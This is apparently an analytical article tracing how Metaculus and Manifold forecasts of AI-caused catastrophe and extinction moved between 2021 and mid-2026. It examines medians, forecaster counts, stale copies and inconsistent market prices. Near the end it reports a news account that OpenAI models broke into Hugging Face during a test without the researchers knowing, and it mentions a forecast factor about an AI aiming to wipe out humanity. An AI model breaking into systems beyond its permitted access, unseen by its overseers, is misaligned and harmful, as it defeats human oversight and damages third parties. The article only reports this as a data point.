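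The tournament used nearly the same threshold for an AI catastrophe as Metaculus. The median forecast by 2100 was 2.13% among 88 superforecasters and 12% among 30 AI experts. Metaculus's 3.06% was much closer to the superforecasters' median.

The superforecasters also gave 9.05% for a catastrophe from any cause, close to the 9.3% implied by Tamay's June 2022 table, but they disagreed with Metaculus about the likely causes. They considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% compared with 2.13%, while Metaculus put AI at 3.06% and nuclear war at 1.87%. Even before ChatGPT, therefore, Metaculus saw AI as a larger share of catastrophic risk than the superforecasters did.

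Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so the tournament is a useful comparison for the start of the doubling but not for its end.

### Looking for readings in between

Several figures from forum posts seem to fall inside the fifteen months, but none helps to date the rise. The most misleading is the 3.99% that Hadshar cites, next to the tournament results, as Metaculus's estimate of an AI catastrophe. Hadshar almost certainly copied it from an old table, because it is identical to Tamay's figure from February 2021, and the accompanying 1.9% for near-extinction is the same edition's 1.88%, rounded. The 3.99% therefore belongs before the fall. Placed inside the fifteen months, between 3.06% and 6.16%, it would suggest a gradual increase.

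Another candidate comes from a 2022 discussion of forecasts by the group Samotsvety. A commenter wondered why Samotsvety put the risk from AI at 25% when Metaculus had it at 2% to 2.5%. The comment links to Besiroglu's October 2019 summary, which contained both aggregates, according to a reply. The numbers on that page may have been three years old by then. If so, the commenter's Metaculus figure may be the near-extinction result whose values are missing from the catalogue entry. If the page updated automatically, the figure could be from 2022. It should stay out of the series until someone recovers a copy of the page.

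The 12.16% and 3.66% figures in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* both appear to come from Tamay's September 2023 table, so they aren't new readings either.

The undated list of seven causes whose shares add up to 132% gives AI 34%. The list is probably from after 4 May 2021, because it includes a question about causes not named elsewhere, and on that day a commenter was still suggesting that Metaculus create one. Compared with the 22% from early 2021, the 34% indicates that AI's share in the community prediction rose by about twelve percentage points, but the timing is unknown.

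The last reading in this period, from 4 March 2024, was a 36% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. The person who recorded it didn't say which aggregate it was, but it was presumably the community prediction. The forecast had been 24% in May 2021, so the odds had increased by a factor of 1.8.

Greater fear of AI could explain some of this increase. That fits with the Metaculus Prediction for the other causes, which barely changed between June 2022 and September 2023. But no forecast of AI's share has the same date as the 36% forecast. The 34% figure is undated, so the two might be years apart, and multiplying them to get 12% would suggest more precision than they support.

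## Metaculus from reasoning models to agents, late 2024 to 2026

From September 2024, enough community predictions survive to follow the whole Ragnarök chain without using the Metaculus Prediction. The implied probability of near-extinction through AI fell from 7.5% in October 2024 to about 2.6% in June 2026, while AI companies were releasing reasoning models and then agents.

In the table, the numbers in brackets are the people who had ever answered the question, where a copy shows them.

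| Date | Global catastrophe | AI is the cause, if there is one | Near-extinction, if AI causes one | Implied AI catastrophe | Implied near-extinction through AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2024 | – | 35% (368) | 65% | – | – |
| October 2024 | 30% (347) | 37% | 68% (226) | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Late 2024 | 30% (351) | – | 57% (230) | – | – |
| January or February 2025 | – | 36.9% (380) | – | – | – |
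| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| About March 2025 | – | 30% (384) | – | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | 35% (394) | – | 25% | – | – |
| Early August 2025 | 35% (398) | 28% (410) | 22% | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Mid-October 2025 | 33% (413) | 27% | 26% (299) | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| Late October 2025 | 35% (413) | 27% (433) | 30% (304) | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| June 2026 | – | 25% (468) | 30% (329) | about 8.8% | about 2.6% |

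Both products for June 2026 use the first question's 35% forecast from the previous autumn, because no later record of that question survives. The forecast has stayed between 30% and 36% since March 2024, and any value in that range would give a near-extinction probability between 2.3% and 2.7%.

Nearly all of the fall happened between October 2024 and August 2025, and most of it came after early 2025, when the implied probability was still 6.6%. The values since August 2025 are too close together to show a trend. Rounding alone means the August figure could be anything from 2.0% to 2.3% and the mid-October figure anything from 2.2% to 2.4%, so the small rise between them may not be real.

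### Putting the copies in order

Most of these readings come from copies of Tamay's question pages, and some of the copies have misleading dates. One copy of Tamay's first question was stored in 2026, but its 35% reading belongs in October 2025, so it doesn't fill the gap in the June row. The news articles next to the forecast are from 28 and 29 October 2025, and the page lists 413 forecasters, the same number as a sidebar from the middle of that month. A copy from 8 November still shows 35% and 413 forecasters.

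Forecaster counts also help date copies of a question, because they shouldn't go down. One copy of Tamay's question about AI's share shows 30% and is probably from about March 2025, because it lists 384 forecasters and a copy from January or February 2025 lists 380. It could be mistaken for a copy from October 2024, but that date would contradict the 37% from the same month and hide a fall of several points in early 2025.

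A search index dates the 57% forecast on the near-extinction question, with 230 forecasters, to 24 December 2024. An undated copy shows 30% with 309 forecasters. That count places the copy between late October 2025, when the question had 304 forecasters, and June 2026, when it had 329.

Sidebars on other question pages fill the gaps for October 2025. The sidebar of Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), in a copy from 12 October, shows the 26% for near-extinction. The sidebar of jzima's extinction question (2017) shows the 33% for a global catastrophe. AI's share was 27% both on 24 October, in the sidebar of Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022), and on 29 October, in that of lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024).

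### The answer that fell furthest

Changing one answer at a time, from its October 2024 value to its latest one, shows how much each contributed to the fall from 7.5%:

Near-extinction if AI causes a catastrophe, 68% to 30%: 0.30 × 0.37 × 0.30 = 3.3%

AI's share of catastrophic risk, 37% to 25%: 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.68 = 5.1%

Global catastrophe from any cause, 30% to 35%: 0.35 × 0.37 × 0.68 = 8.8%

Most of the change came from the third question in the chain, about how severe an AI catastrophe would be. The change in that forecast alone would have cut the implied probability by more than half. The fall in AI's share of catastrophic risk would have cut it by about a third, while the higher forecast for catastrophes in general raised it.

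The median on this severity question overstates at least the first part of the movement. Between October and December 2024 it fell 11 points, from 68% to 57%, while the mean fell only 4.5 points, from 60% to 55.5%. Opinion was so divided that a few new answers could move the median a lot. In October 2025 the median rose from 26% to 30% in under three weeks, as the number of people who had answered rose from 299 to 304.

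Even so, a fall from 68% to 30% that lasted until the following summer is too large to dismiss as noise. The forecast was at or below 30% in every surviving copy from mid-2025 onwards. More than a hundred people had joined the question since October 2024, but it is unclear whether they caused the fall.

The June 2025 update to automatic withdrawal may also have contributed, if many old, high forecasts expired that summer. The archived pages don't show how many forecasts were still active, so they can't confirm or rule this out. But expiry after June can't explain the earlier fall from 68% to 50%, which is about two-fifths of the total fall to the August low. If the March date is right, it also can't explain the drop in AI's share from 37% to 30%.

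Forecasters didn't lower their answers about the severity of catastrophes from "other risks", the series' category for unnamed causes. In October 2024, they gave a 22% chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, compared with 68% for one caused by AI. By August 2025, Tamay's page showed 23.9% for other risks and 22% for AI. The comparison is uneven, because only 34 people had answered the question about other risks by late October 2025, and a forecast can stay the same simply because nobody visits the question.

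### Less deadly, and somewhat less likely

A lower answer on severity doesn't mean that forecasters stopped expecting AI to kill large numbers of people. Subtracting near-extinction from the probability of an AI catastrophe leaves the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity but falls short of 95%. Including the early-2021 community predictions, the chain gives:

| Implied probability by 2100 | Early 2021 | October 2024 | June 2026 |
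|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 5.3% | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| Near-extinction through AI | 2.7% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| AI catastrophe short of near-extinction | 2.6% | 3.6% | 6.1% |

(The last column is a tenth of a point out because of rounding.)

By June 2026 the implied chance of near-extinction was back where it had been in early 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It had nearly tripled in between.

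The implied probability of the less extreme catastrophe, by contrast, rose by a factor of 1.7 between October 2024 and June 2026, to more than twice its early 2021 level. Metaculus forecasters therefore became less worried about the worst outcome in this period but, on these numbers, more worried about a disaster that kills, say, one or two billion people.

One explanation is that forecasters came to imagine a different kind of AI catastrophe. Those who think mainly of a system that seizes control and has no use for humans will give a high answer on severity, while those who think of an AI-assisted engineered disease or an automated war that escalates out of control will usually expect many survivors. If more forecasters came to think of disease or war, the severity answer would fall and the chance of a survivable catastrophe would rise, which is the pattern here. The numbers can't confirm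 this explanation, because they come from multiplying medians of different groups, and a crowd with fewer pessimists on the severity question would produce the same pattern.

### Did other dangers crowd out AI?

AI's share fell partly because forecasters saw more danger from other causes. In October 2024 the chain implied an 11.1% chance of an AI catastrophe and, ignoring overlaps, about a 19% chance of a catastrophe with another cause. Using the 35% chance of any catastrophe from autumn 2025 and the 25% AI share from June 2026, those figures become 8.8% and about 26%.

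If the forecast risk from AI had stayed at 11.1% while the total rose to 35%, AI's share would have fallen from 37% to about 32%. Its share in June 2026 was 25%. Growth in other risks therefore accounts for about five points of the twelve-point drop, and a lower forecast for AI accounts for the other seven.

The last part of the decline, from 27% in October 2025 to 25% in June 2026, may have nothing to do with AI. A rise in the answer to the first question from 35% to 38% would be enough to keep the implied risk of an AI catastrophe unchanged. The Iran war, which had its own section in the Metaculus menu by June 2026, gave forecasters an obvious reason to worry about something other than AI. The missing reading of the first question therefore matters most for this part of the decline.

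The spread of answers on AI's share also narrowed. In early 2025 the middle half of forecasts ran from 15% to 75%. By about March it ran from 10% to 66.6%, and a copy of Tamay's page that a search index dates to 11 August 2025 shows 13% to 54%. Overall, the upper quartile fell by 21 points and the lower by only 2. Most of the fall was therefore among the higher answers, either because the more worried forecasters lowered theirs or because they came to make up a smaller part of the crowd.

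The first question shows no such narrowing. Its median was 35% in both mid-2025 and early August, but the answers on both sides of it shifted downwards. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 67% in the earlier copy and from 10% to 60% in the later one.

### No delay in the expected date

Between December 2024 and 12 October 2025, the severity forecast fell by more than half, but the forecast date of a catastrophe changed little. The median date in Metaculus' linked question, *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), was June 2036 in December 2024, October 2036 in August 2025 and April 2036 by 12 October 2025. These dates give little support to the idea that forecasters judged dangerous AI less deadly because they had come to think it was much further away, leaving more time to prepare.

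The steady median may reflect opinions that nobody had revisited, since only three more people answered the timing question in those ten months, raising the total from 161 to 164. However, a question with many more forecasters points the same way. By June 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive, and their median was February 2033. Whatever lowered the chain, the typical forecast on the site still put general AI less than seven years away.

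The timing question also allows the chain to be compared with forecasts for earlier dates. In October 2025, forecasters put three-quarters of the probability of an AI catastrophe this century before the end of 2051. Three-quarters of the chain's 9.5% in late October is about 7%. Even after its fall, then, the chain implied a much higher risk than the 2% by 2050 that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports for experts.

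### Missing reasons

Hardly anyone on Metaculus explained the change in writing. The question about AI's share had 40 comments in September 2024 and 45 in a copy from 21 June 2026, although a hundred more people had answered it by then. The severity question went from 13 comments to 22 while 103 more people answered it. The archived copies preserve the number of comments but not their text, so there is no direct evidence of why forecasters lowered their answers.

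Metaculus users can also give reasons by adding "key factors" to a question and voting on them. The lists of key factors were still empty in the latest copies of all three questions that show them. The only surviving key factor comes from the much busier question about human extinction from any cause. By November 2025, that question listed the possibility of an AI smarter than humans with the goal of wiping them out, which had 26 votes and was labeled as making extinction more likely.

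The remaining option is to infer the cause from timing. In the month after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, AI's share rose from 35% to 37% and the severity answer rose from 65% to 68%. Those increases are consistent with the idea that every advance in capability makes forecasters more worried, but both figures fell during 2025, contrary to that idea.

### The record stops in June 2026

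The last surviving forecasts from the chain, dated 20 and 21 June 2026, predate the events most likely to have changed them. According to a Bloomberg article republished in Greek by insider.gr in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and that the researchers running the test had not known. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was open to slowing development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for a slowdown.

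The same article says that the people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and that the summer's events brought their fears into public view. The fall in the Metaculus chain fits the first claim, but no surviving reading can be used to test the second. A value from the downloaded history is needed to tell whether forecasters became more worried after the Hugging Face break-in.

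On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that tracks the risk of AI catastrophes almost in real time. Its forecasts come from a group of language models, so they don't measure what a human crowd believed and can't replace the missing reading. Adding them to the end of the Metaculus series would create a much worse break than the one between Metaculus's own two aggregates.

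The June readings of 25% for AI's share and 30% for severity provide a baseline for the download. The severity answer rose from 22% to 30% between August and October 2025, so another eight-point rise after July 2026 would have a precedent. AI's share had stayed between 25% and 28% since August 2025, so a jump to 35% would deserve much more attention, provided that the forecast for a global catastrophe had not fallen at the same time.

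## Checking other extinction questions and markets

If forecasters changed their minds about AI, separate forecasts of the same danger should have moved in the same direction at about the same time. Their levels can differ because they cover different outcomes and dates. But a change that appears only in the Ragnarök chain may reflect the few hundred people who answered it more than opinion about AI in general.

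Metaculus has four other questions close enough to compare, and Manifold has several markets. The Metaculus questions are on the same website as the chain and probably have many of the same users, so a change to the site could shift the forecasts on all of them at once, which makes Manifold the more independent check.

The table gives the Metaculus readings from late 2024 onwards, with the number of forecasters in brackets where a copy shows it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

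| Question | October 2024 to January 2025 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 578: Will humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause? | – | – | 1% (about 1,750) |
| 27035: Will AI cut the population below 5,000 before 2100? | 1% (44) | 2% | 2% (76) |
| 26244: Will humans be extinct five years after AGI? | 1% (70) | 7% | 2% (142) |
| 12840: How high is existential risk if AGI arrives in 2025–2029? | – | 50% | 50% |
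| For comparison: near-extinction through AI, implied by the chain | 7.5% | 6.6% | 2.8% |

### A forecast stuck near 1%

The question about extinction from any cause is the most active of the four, but it's a poor way to detect change. Its median was 1% in July 2019 and March 2021, and jzima's page showed 1% again in October 2025. A Manifold trader quoted it at 1.4% in an undated comment, probably from 2023, since another trader in the discussion described 2030 as seven years away. A forum discussion from September 2023 or later includes figures of 0.3% and then 0.5%, but only the 0.5% is labeled as the community prediction.

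Rounding hardly matters near 50%, where it hides a change of one point in fifty. But a displayed 1% can mean 0.5% or just under 1.5%. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the extinction forecast could have doubled along with the Metaculus Prediction for near-extinction through AI, rising from 0.7% to 1.4%, and still have been displayed as 1% throughout.

The forecast also covers other causes of extinction, which makes a change in the AI risk harder to see. If AI accounted for 0.4 points of a 0.8% forecast and that part doubled, the total would rise only to 1.2%. The flat line is therefore weak evidence that opinion on AI stayed the same. A proper test would need the downloaded history, which should include decimals.

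This question also shows that dating copies by their forecaster counts can put them in the wrong order. The October 2025 copy lists 1,800 forecasters and 371 comments, while a November copy of jzima's page lists 1,700 forecasters and 374 comments. Before rounding, the forecaster count probably fell from just above 1,750 to just below it, perhaps because some people deleted their accounts.

### The case that 1% was too low

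In the 2023 discussion on Manifold, the trader jack argued that other Metaculus forecasts pointed to a much higher risk. The argument multiplies five of them:

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| A weak form of AGI exists by the start of 2027 | 50% |
| Superintelligence, AI far smarter than people, follows within three years | 48% |
| The transition to superintelligence goes badly | 50% |
| An AI catastrophe becomes a near-extinction | 75% |
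| Humanity dies out after losing 95% of its population | 40% |

The product is a 3.6% chance of extinction through AI by about 2030. The Metaculus forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1.4%. These can't both be right, because the second probability includes the first and so must be at least as high.

The weak point in the multiplication is the step from the third forecast to the fourth. Metaculus counted a transition as good if widely held moral ideals ended up guiding the future, so a bad transition might kill nobody. But the 75% applies only if an AI catastrophe has killed at least a tenth of humanity. The multiplication leaves out the probability that a bad transition becomes such a catastrophe.

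jack thought the true product should be higher, because the events tend to occur together: a world that reaches weak AGI quickly is also likelier to reach superintelligence quickly. Another trader objected that no plausible mechanism would kill every last person, and put total extinction about ten times lower than a catastrophe. On that view, a low extinction forecast can sit alongside considerable fear of AI.

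### Two crowds behind one median

The question about a population below 5,000 is a closer measure of the risk that AI causes human extinction. Published estimates of the smallest population that can sustain itself in the wild have a median of 4,169 individuals across species, so 5,000 survivors would be near the minimum. To count, the collapse must also have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the year before it.

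In January 2025, lbiii's question had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1% among 44 forecasters. Assuming that the mean gives everyone equal weight, it is possible to work out how far apart they were:

All 44 answers together: 44 × 19.1 = 840 percentage points

The lower 22 answers: at most 22 × 1.0 = 22 points

Average of the upper 22: at least (840 − 22) / 22 = 37%

Half the crowd put the risk at 1% or less, and the other half's forecasts averaged at least 37%. The median is at the top of the sceptical half, so a few new answers could move it a long way, as they could on the chain's severity question.

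This may have happened on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, which the user will_aldred (2024) opened on 22 July 2024. In October 2024, its 70 forecasters had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%, so by the same calculation the upper half averaged at least 25%. The median rose to 7% by early 2025, then fell to 2% by October, when the question had 142 forecasters.

A few new forecasters can move a crowd's median substantially even if no one already in the crowd changes their answer. Suppose nine people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The median is 1% and the mean is about 15%. If two newcomers answer 50%, the median rises to 7%. If two more then answer 0.5%, it returns to 1%.

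The later reading and the question about extinction from any cause both make it much less believable that fear of extinction rose sevenfold between October 2024 and early 2025, in the months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. If AGI arrives before 2095, extinction within five years of it is also extinction before 2100. Metaculus forecasters mostly expect AGI in the 2030s, so they can't consistently give 7% to the first outcome and 1% to the second. The 2% from October 2025 is easier to reconcile with that 1%, since rounding alone could nearly account for the difference.

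### Risk by the date AGI arrives

Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) collects a separate forecast for each period in which AGI might arrive. Anyone who follows only the nearest period will miss the change in the later ones:

| AGI arrives in | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 29% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 12% | 16% |
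| 2060–2099 | 8% | 15% |

The forecast for the last period nearly doubled in the same year that the chain fell. In late 2025 the site still showed 50% for an AGI that arrived between October 2022 and the end of 2024. That figure may be stale, since the period was already over.

Even a fresh 50% in every reading wouldn't mean that overall worry had stayed the same. Overall risk is the sum, across periods, of the chance that AGI arrives in that period times the risk if it does. Suppose a striking new model convinces forecasters to move 20 points of probability from 2040–2059 to 2025–2029. With the late-2025 figures, overall risk rises by

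0.20 × (50 − 16) = 6.8 percentage points

although no number in the table has changed. A capability advance could plausibly work in just this way, by changing when people expect AGI rather than how dangerous they think an early one would be.

The levels are also much higher than those on the extinction questions. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2099, the late-2025 figures imply a risk of at least 15%. This doesn't strictly contradict a 2% risk of a collapse below 5,000 people, because existential risk, as researchers usually define it, includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their long-term prospects. For both forecasts to be right, though, well over four-fifths of existential catastrophes would have to leave more than 5,000 survivors. It seems more likely that the forecasts differ because different people answered different questions.

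### Did the other questions follow the chain down?

Between early 2025 and late October, the chain's implied probability of near-extinction through AI fell by 58%, from 6.6% to 2.8%. The forecast for a population below 5,000 was 2% on both dates. A 58% fall would have been visible despite rounding, because even a forecast just under 2.5%, the highest that displays as 2%, would have dropped to about 1.1% and appeared as 1%.

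Both sets of numbers can be right only if forecasters believed in early 2025 that about 30% of near-extinctions through AI would end with fewer than 5,000 people, and by October believed that about 70% would. The most closely related forecast fell instead. Metaculus users put the chance that humanity dies out after its population drops below 400 million at 40% in 2023, according to jack's list, and at 22% in October 2025. That question covers every cause and few people have answered it, but it doesn't support a rise from 30% to 70%.

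The forecast for five years after AGI fell along with the chain, from 7% to 2%, but it had been at 1% in October 2024, when the chain was at its highest. Together, these questions don't show that fear of extinction fell generally on Metaculus in 2025. The chain's forecasts did fall, but the change may not extend far beyond the people who made them.

The rise around GPT-4 is harder to check, because two of the four questions opened only in the summer of 2024. The extinction question goes back to 2017, and the question on AGI's arrival date goes back to 8 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's release. Only these two have downloaded histories to compare with the chain for 2023.

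### Yudkowsky's market on a price

On Manifold, as on Metaculus, nobody would be left to collect the reward for predicting extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction through AI is highly likely, designed a market to get around this. Traders bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but Manifold is due to cancel the market in 2027 and return everyone's mana. Until then, gains and losses count towards a trader's balance, so someone who buys Yes shares at 13% and sells them at 20% can use the profit on other markets.

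Traders therefore bet on how the price will move. This gives worried people a reason to buy, since they can gain if others become worried later, and it should make the market sensitive to changes in mood. But the price isn't tied to the outcome, so a price of 13% means roughly that traders expect other traders to pay 13% in future.

In early 2025, Yudkowsky's market stood at 13%, while a nearly identical one by Martin Randall, which runs to its deadline, stood at 5%. The gap can last for years, because the trade that would normally close it makes money only if the two prices converge before the markets end. A trader would buy a Yes share in Randall's market for 0.05 mana and a No share in Yudkowsky's for 0.87, a total cost of 0.92 for a pair that would normally return 1. Nobody could collect if humanity died out, and if humanity survives, the Yes share is worthless and Yudkowsky's market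 is cancelled, which refunds only the 0.87.

The traders may also differ, since people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to come across his market than Randall's. Either way, the two markets' prices for the same event differed by eight points at about the same time. That gap is larger than any change over time in the surviving Manifold record with a firm date and platform.

### Prices that behave like polls

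scrooge mcduck, who creates markets on AI disasters, says that prices on questions about AI wiping out humanity "trade more like opinion polls". Even No holders, who would be alive to collect, can earn more elsewhere. At a price of 5% in early 2025, a No share in Randall's market cost 0.95 mana and would pay 1 in 2030, a return of about 1% a year. At 14% in June 2026, a No share in a market for 2100 returned about 0.2% a year. A sceptic who is certain that humanity will survive has almost no reason to lock up mana in order to correct that price.

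Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists many markets of this type, which a commenter there calls "mana-weighted polls". They can still show a change of opinion, but traders with larger balances have more influence, and many of the markets have few traders.

In early 2025, markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood between 12% and 13%. One would expect such similar figures from a poll. Taken literally, they leave at most about one percentage point of risk for the ninety years after 2060. Metaculus forecasters put a larger share of the risk later. Asked when the last human would die if an AI catastrophe ends humanity before 2300, they gave a median of February 2046 in the sidebar of jzima's October 2025 page, but placed a quarter of the probability after 2086.

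The prices are also sometimes logically inconsistent. In the 2023 discussion on Manifold, the market for extinction from any cause before 2030 had a lower price than Randall's market for extinction through AI by the same date, even though extinction from any cause includes extinction through AI. jack blamed poor incentives and the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than the broader event that includes it.

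Choosing a smaller death toll doesn't fully solve the payment problem. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires those deaths to occur within three months, and stood at 5% in March 2025 with only seven traders. Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. If he's right, the bet pays only in the narrower case where hundreds of millions die and Manifold keeps operating. Another trader asked why the death toll should jump from almost nobody to everybody. Forecasters on the Metaculus severity question disagree about the same thing.

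### The surviving price history

| Date | AI wipes out humanity before | Price |
|---|---|---|
| About spring 2023 | 2100, platform unknown | 25% |
| 17 January 2025 | 2026 | 1% |
| 17 January 2025 | 2030, probably Randall's market | 4% |
| Early 2025 | 2030, Randall's market | 5% |
| Early 2025 | 2030, Yudkowsky's market | 13% |
| Early 2025 | 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 | 12% to 13% |
| June 2026 | 2100 | 14% |

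The two prices from 17 January 2025 come from the related markets listed under Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*. That 4% and the 13% on Yudkowsky's market come from different markets, so joining them would make fear of extinction appear to triple around the time the Chinese company DeepSeek's new model made headlines worldwide.

The 25% is the only figure that might date from the weeks around GPT-4 and the open letters. Stat Significant's *The AI Forecast* attributes it to "markets" without naming one. The article is undated, but it mentions deepfakes of the pope, which spread in March 2023. If the 25% came from Manifold, the price there had roughly halved by early 2025, which would fit a peak in fear in spring 2023. But the article also uses a question about a "positive transition" that matches one on Metaculus, so the 25% could come from a source other than Manifold. The figure can't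 show whether forecasts jumped when GPT-4 came out, because there is no earlier price to compare it with.

The June 2026 price, from Manifold's *Markets by James Dillard*, has a firmer basis because the market had 814 traders. The listing, hosted on an outside site, gives the amount traded as $4.2 million, but this is presumably in mana rather than dollars, since Manifold had gone back to play money by then. If this is the same 2100 market that stood at 12% to 13% in early 2025, its price rose by one or two percentage points while the Metaculus chain's near-extinction figure fell by more than half.

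Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* avoids the payment problem by assuming survival. Its creator promises to poll experts in 2100 on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The price was 36% in January 2025 and 38% that September, so it didn't fall with the chain either. Only 17 people had traded, and they disagreed about whether the market could work. One expected enormous hindsight bias from experts who know that humanity survived. Another replied that people have estimated the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without that problem.

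No surviving Manifold price dates from after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so the effect of that summer's incidents is unmeasured here too. Manifold's trade records should be able to fill the gap, but prices in the markets that end in 2030 need a correction. They should drift down as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for the event to happen. A price of 5% in early 2025 implies a risk of about 1% a year, or only 3.3% over the time left in October 2026. If Randall's market were still at 5% by then, its traders would in effect have raised their estimate of the yearly risk by half. The 2100 market has almost no such drift, and the correction is negligible in all of these markets when comparing prices over the few days around an event.

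## Forecasts of AI disasters with smaller death tolls

Almost all forecasters would survive an AI disaster that killed a few hundred people, and could still collect their points or mana. Most questions about such disasters also close within a few years, so their outcomes will eventually show how accurate the forecasts were.

Two related questions have resolved No. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), dschwarz and will_aldred asked whether an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for such a disaster before 2025. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had the same deadline. The final forecasts were 0.5% and 0.4%, respectively. It's easy to be right just before a deadline, so the forecasts from 2023 would be a better test, but the archived pages don't show them.

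### Malfunctions before 2032

Two Metaculus questions share the title *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. One has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the other has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. In both, the AI has to behave unexpectedly. A disaster doesn't count if someone ordered the AI to cause it, or if people caused it through negligence, such as failing to monitor the system.

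The number of people who had answered is in brackets where a copy shows it.

| Date | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | – | 25% |
| December 2024 | – | 25% (36) |
| January 2025 | 75% (135) | – |
| Early 2025 | 80% | 25% |
| October 2025 | 80% (141) | 40% (41) |

No opening value or 2026 reading survives for either question. Both questions measure damage in 2021 dollars, so they probably date from 2021 or soon after. If so, their downloaded forecast histories should cover the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

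The October 2024 figure comes from a forecaster's comment in Samotsvety (2024). In the same comment, the forecaster wrote that Metaculus gave AI a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, less than half of what the Ragnarök chain implied that month. The forecaster may have used old numbers, but the December copy also shows 25%.

At a constant yearly risk, 80% at the start of 2025 should drift down to about 76% by October, so a forecast that stays at 80% has in effect risen slightly. For the larger disaster, the forecast implies these yearly rates:

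Early 2025: −ln(1 − 0.25) / 7 = 4.1% a year

October 2025: −ln(1 − 0.40) / 6.2 = 8.2% a year

The implied yearly risk doubled, but only five more people had answered, and they could have caused much of the increase if they all gave high answers. The forecast for the smaller disaster is more reliable, and it rose by at most five points.

### Prices that nobody updated

Manifold's market on an incident with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage has a separate price for each deadline:

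| By the end of | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% |

Manifold's July prices were identical to its April prices, so they were probably stale. They also implied only two percentage points of risk in 2029 but sixteen in 2030, and there is no obvious reason why 2030 should be eight times as dangerous. By October, those figures were eight and nine points. The rise from 55% to 62% for 2029 therefore looks more like a corrected mistake than growing fear, while the fall for 2025 mostly reflects how little of the year was left.

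The Manifold market's creator told traders that a disaster would clearly count if humans had failed to check on the AI as a contract required. Metaculus excludes that kind of negligence, so after the same accident Manifold's question could resolve Yes and Metaculus's could resolve No. One trader asked whether the CrowdStrike bug, which crashed computers around the world in July 2024, would qualify if ChatGPT had written the code. The creator was reluctant to blame the AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted. Such cases will become harder to judge as AI writes more software.

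### Ten thousand deaths at a higher price than one thousand

Manifold has a series of markets on the same kind of AI disaster at rising death tolls. In early 2025, the price was 55% for a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 and 56% for one that kills at least 10,000. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each of the two markets had fewer than 15 traders.

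A trader could have bought Yes on 1,000 deaths for 0.55 mana and No on 10,000 deaths for 0.44. The pair would have cost 0.99 mana and paid at least 1 whatever happened, but a guaranteed profit of 1% over as much as four years gives traders little incentive to buy it.

The series also has markets with a deadline of 2040, which reveal a much larger error. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* lists their prices in April 2025:

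| Deaths from one AI disaster before 2040 | Price |
|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% |
| At least 1,000 | 60% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% |
| At least 1 million | 25% |
| At least 10 million | 18% |
| At least 100 million | 16% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% |

Manifold traders put the probability of 10,000 deaths before 2040 at 36%, twenty points below the probability they had given for 10,000 deaths before 2029 a few months earlier, even though the later deadline allows more time. If the earlier price still stood, a trader could have bought YES for 2040 and NO for 2029 for a total of 0.80 mana per pair of shares, and received at least 1 mana by January 2029. In a busy market, traders would close that gap within minutes. The market for 10 million deaths had nine traders, who appear to have traded only 262 mana in total, about half of what Manifold once gave each new user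 for free.

Among the markets for 2029, the one on 100,000 deaths had the most traders, with 28. Its exact price in early 2025 is lost, as are all later prices, but in early 2025 it was below 32% and had been fairly stable for several months. A price above 29% would have been inconsistent with the price of the 2040 market.

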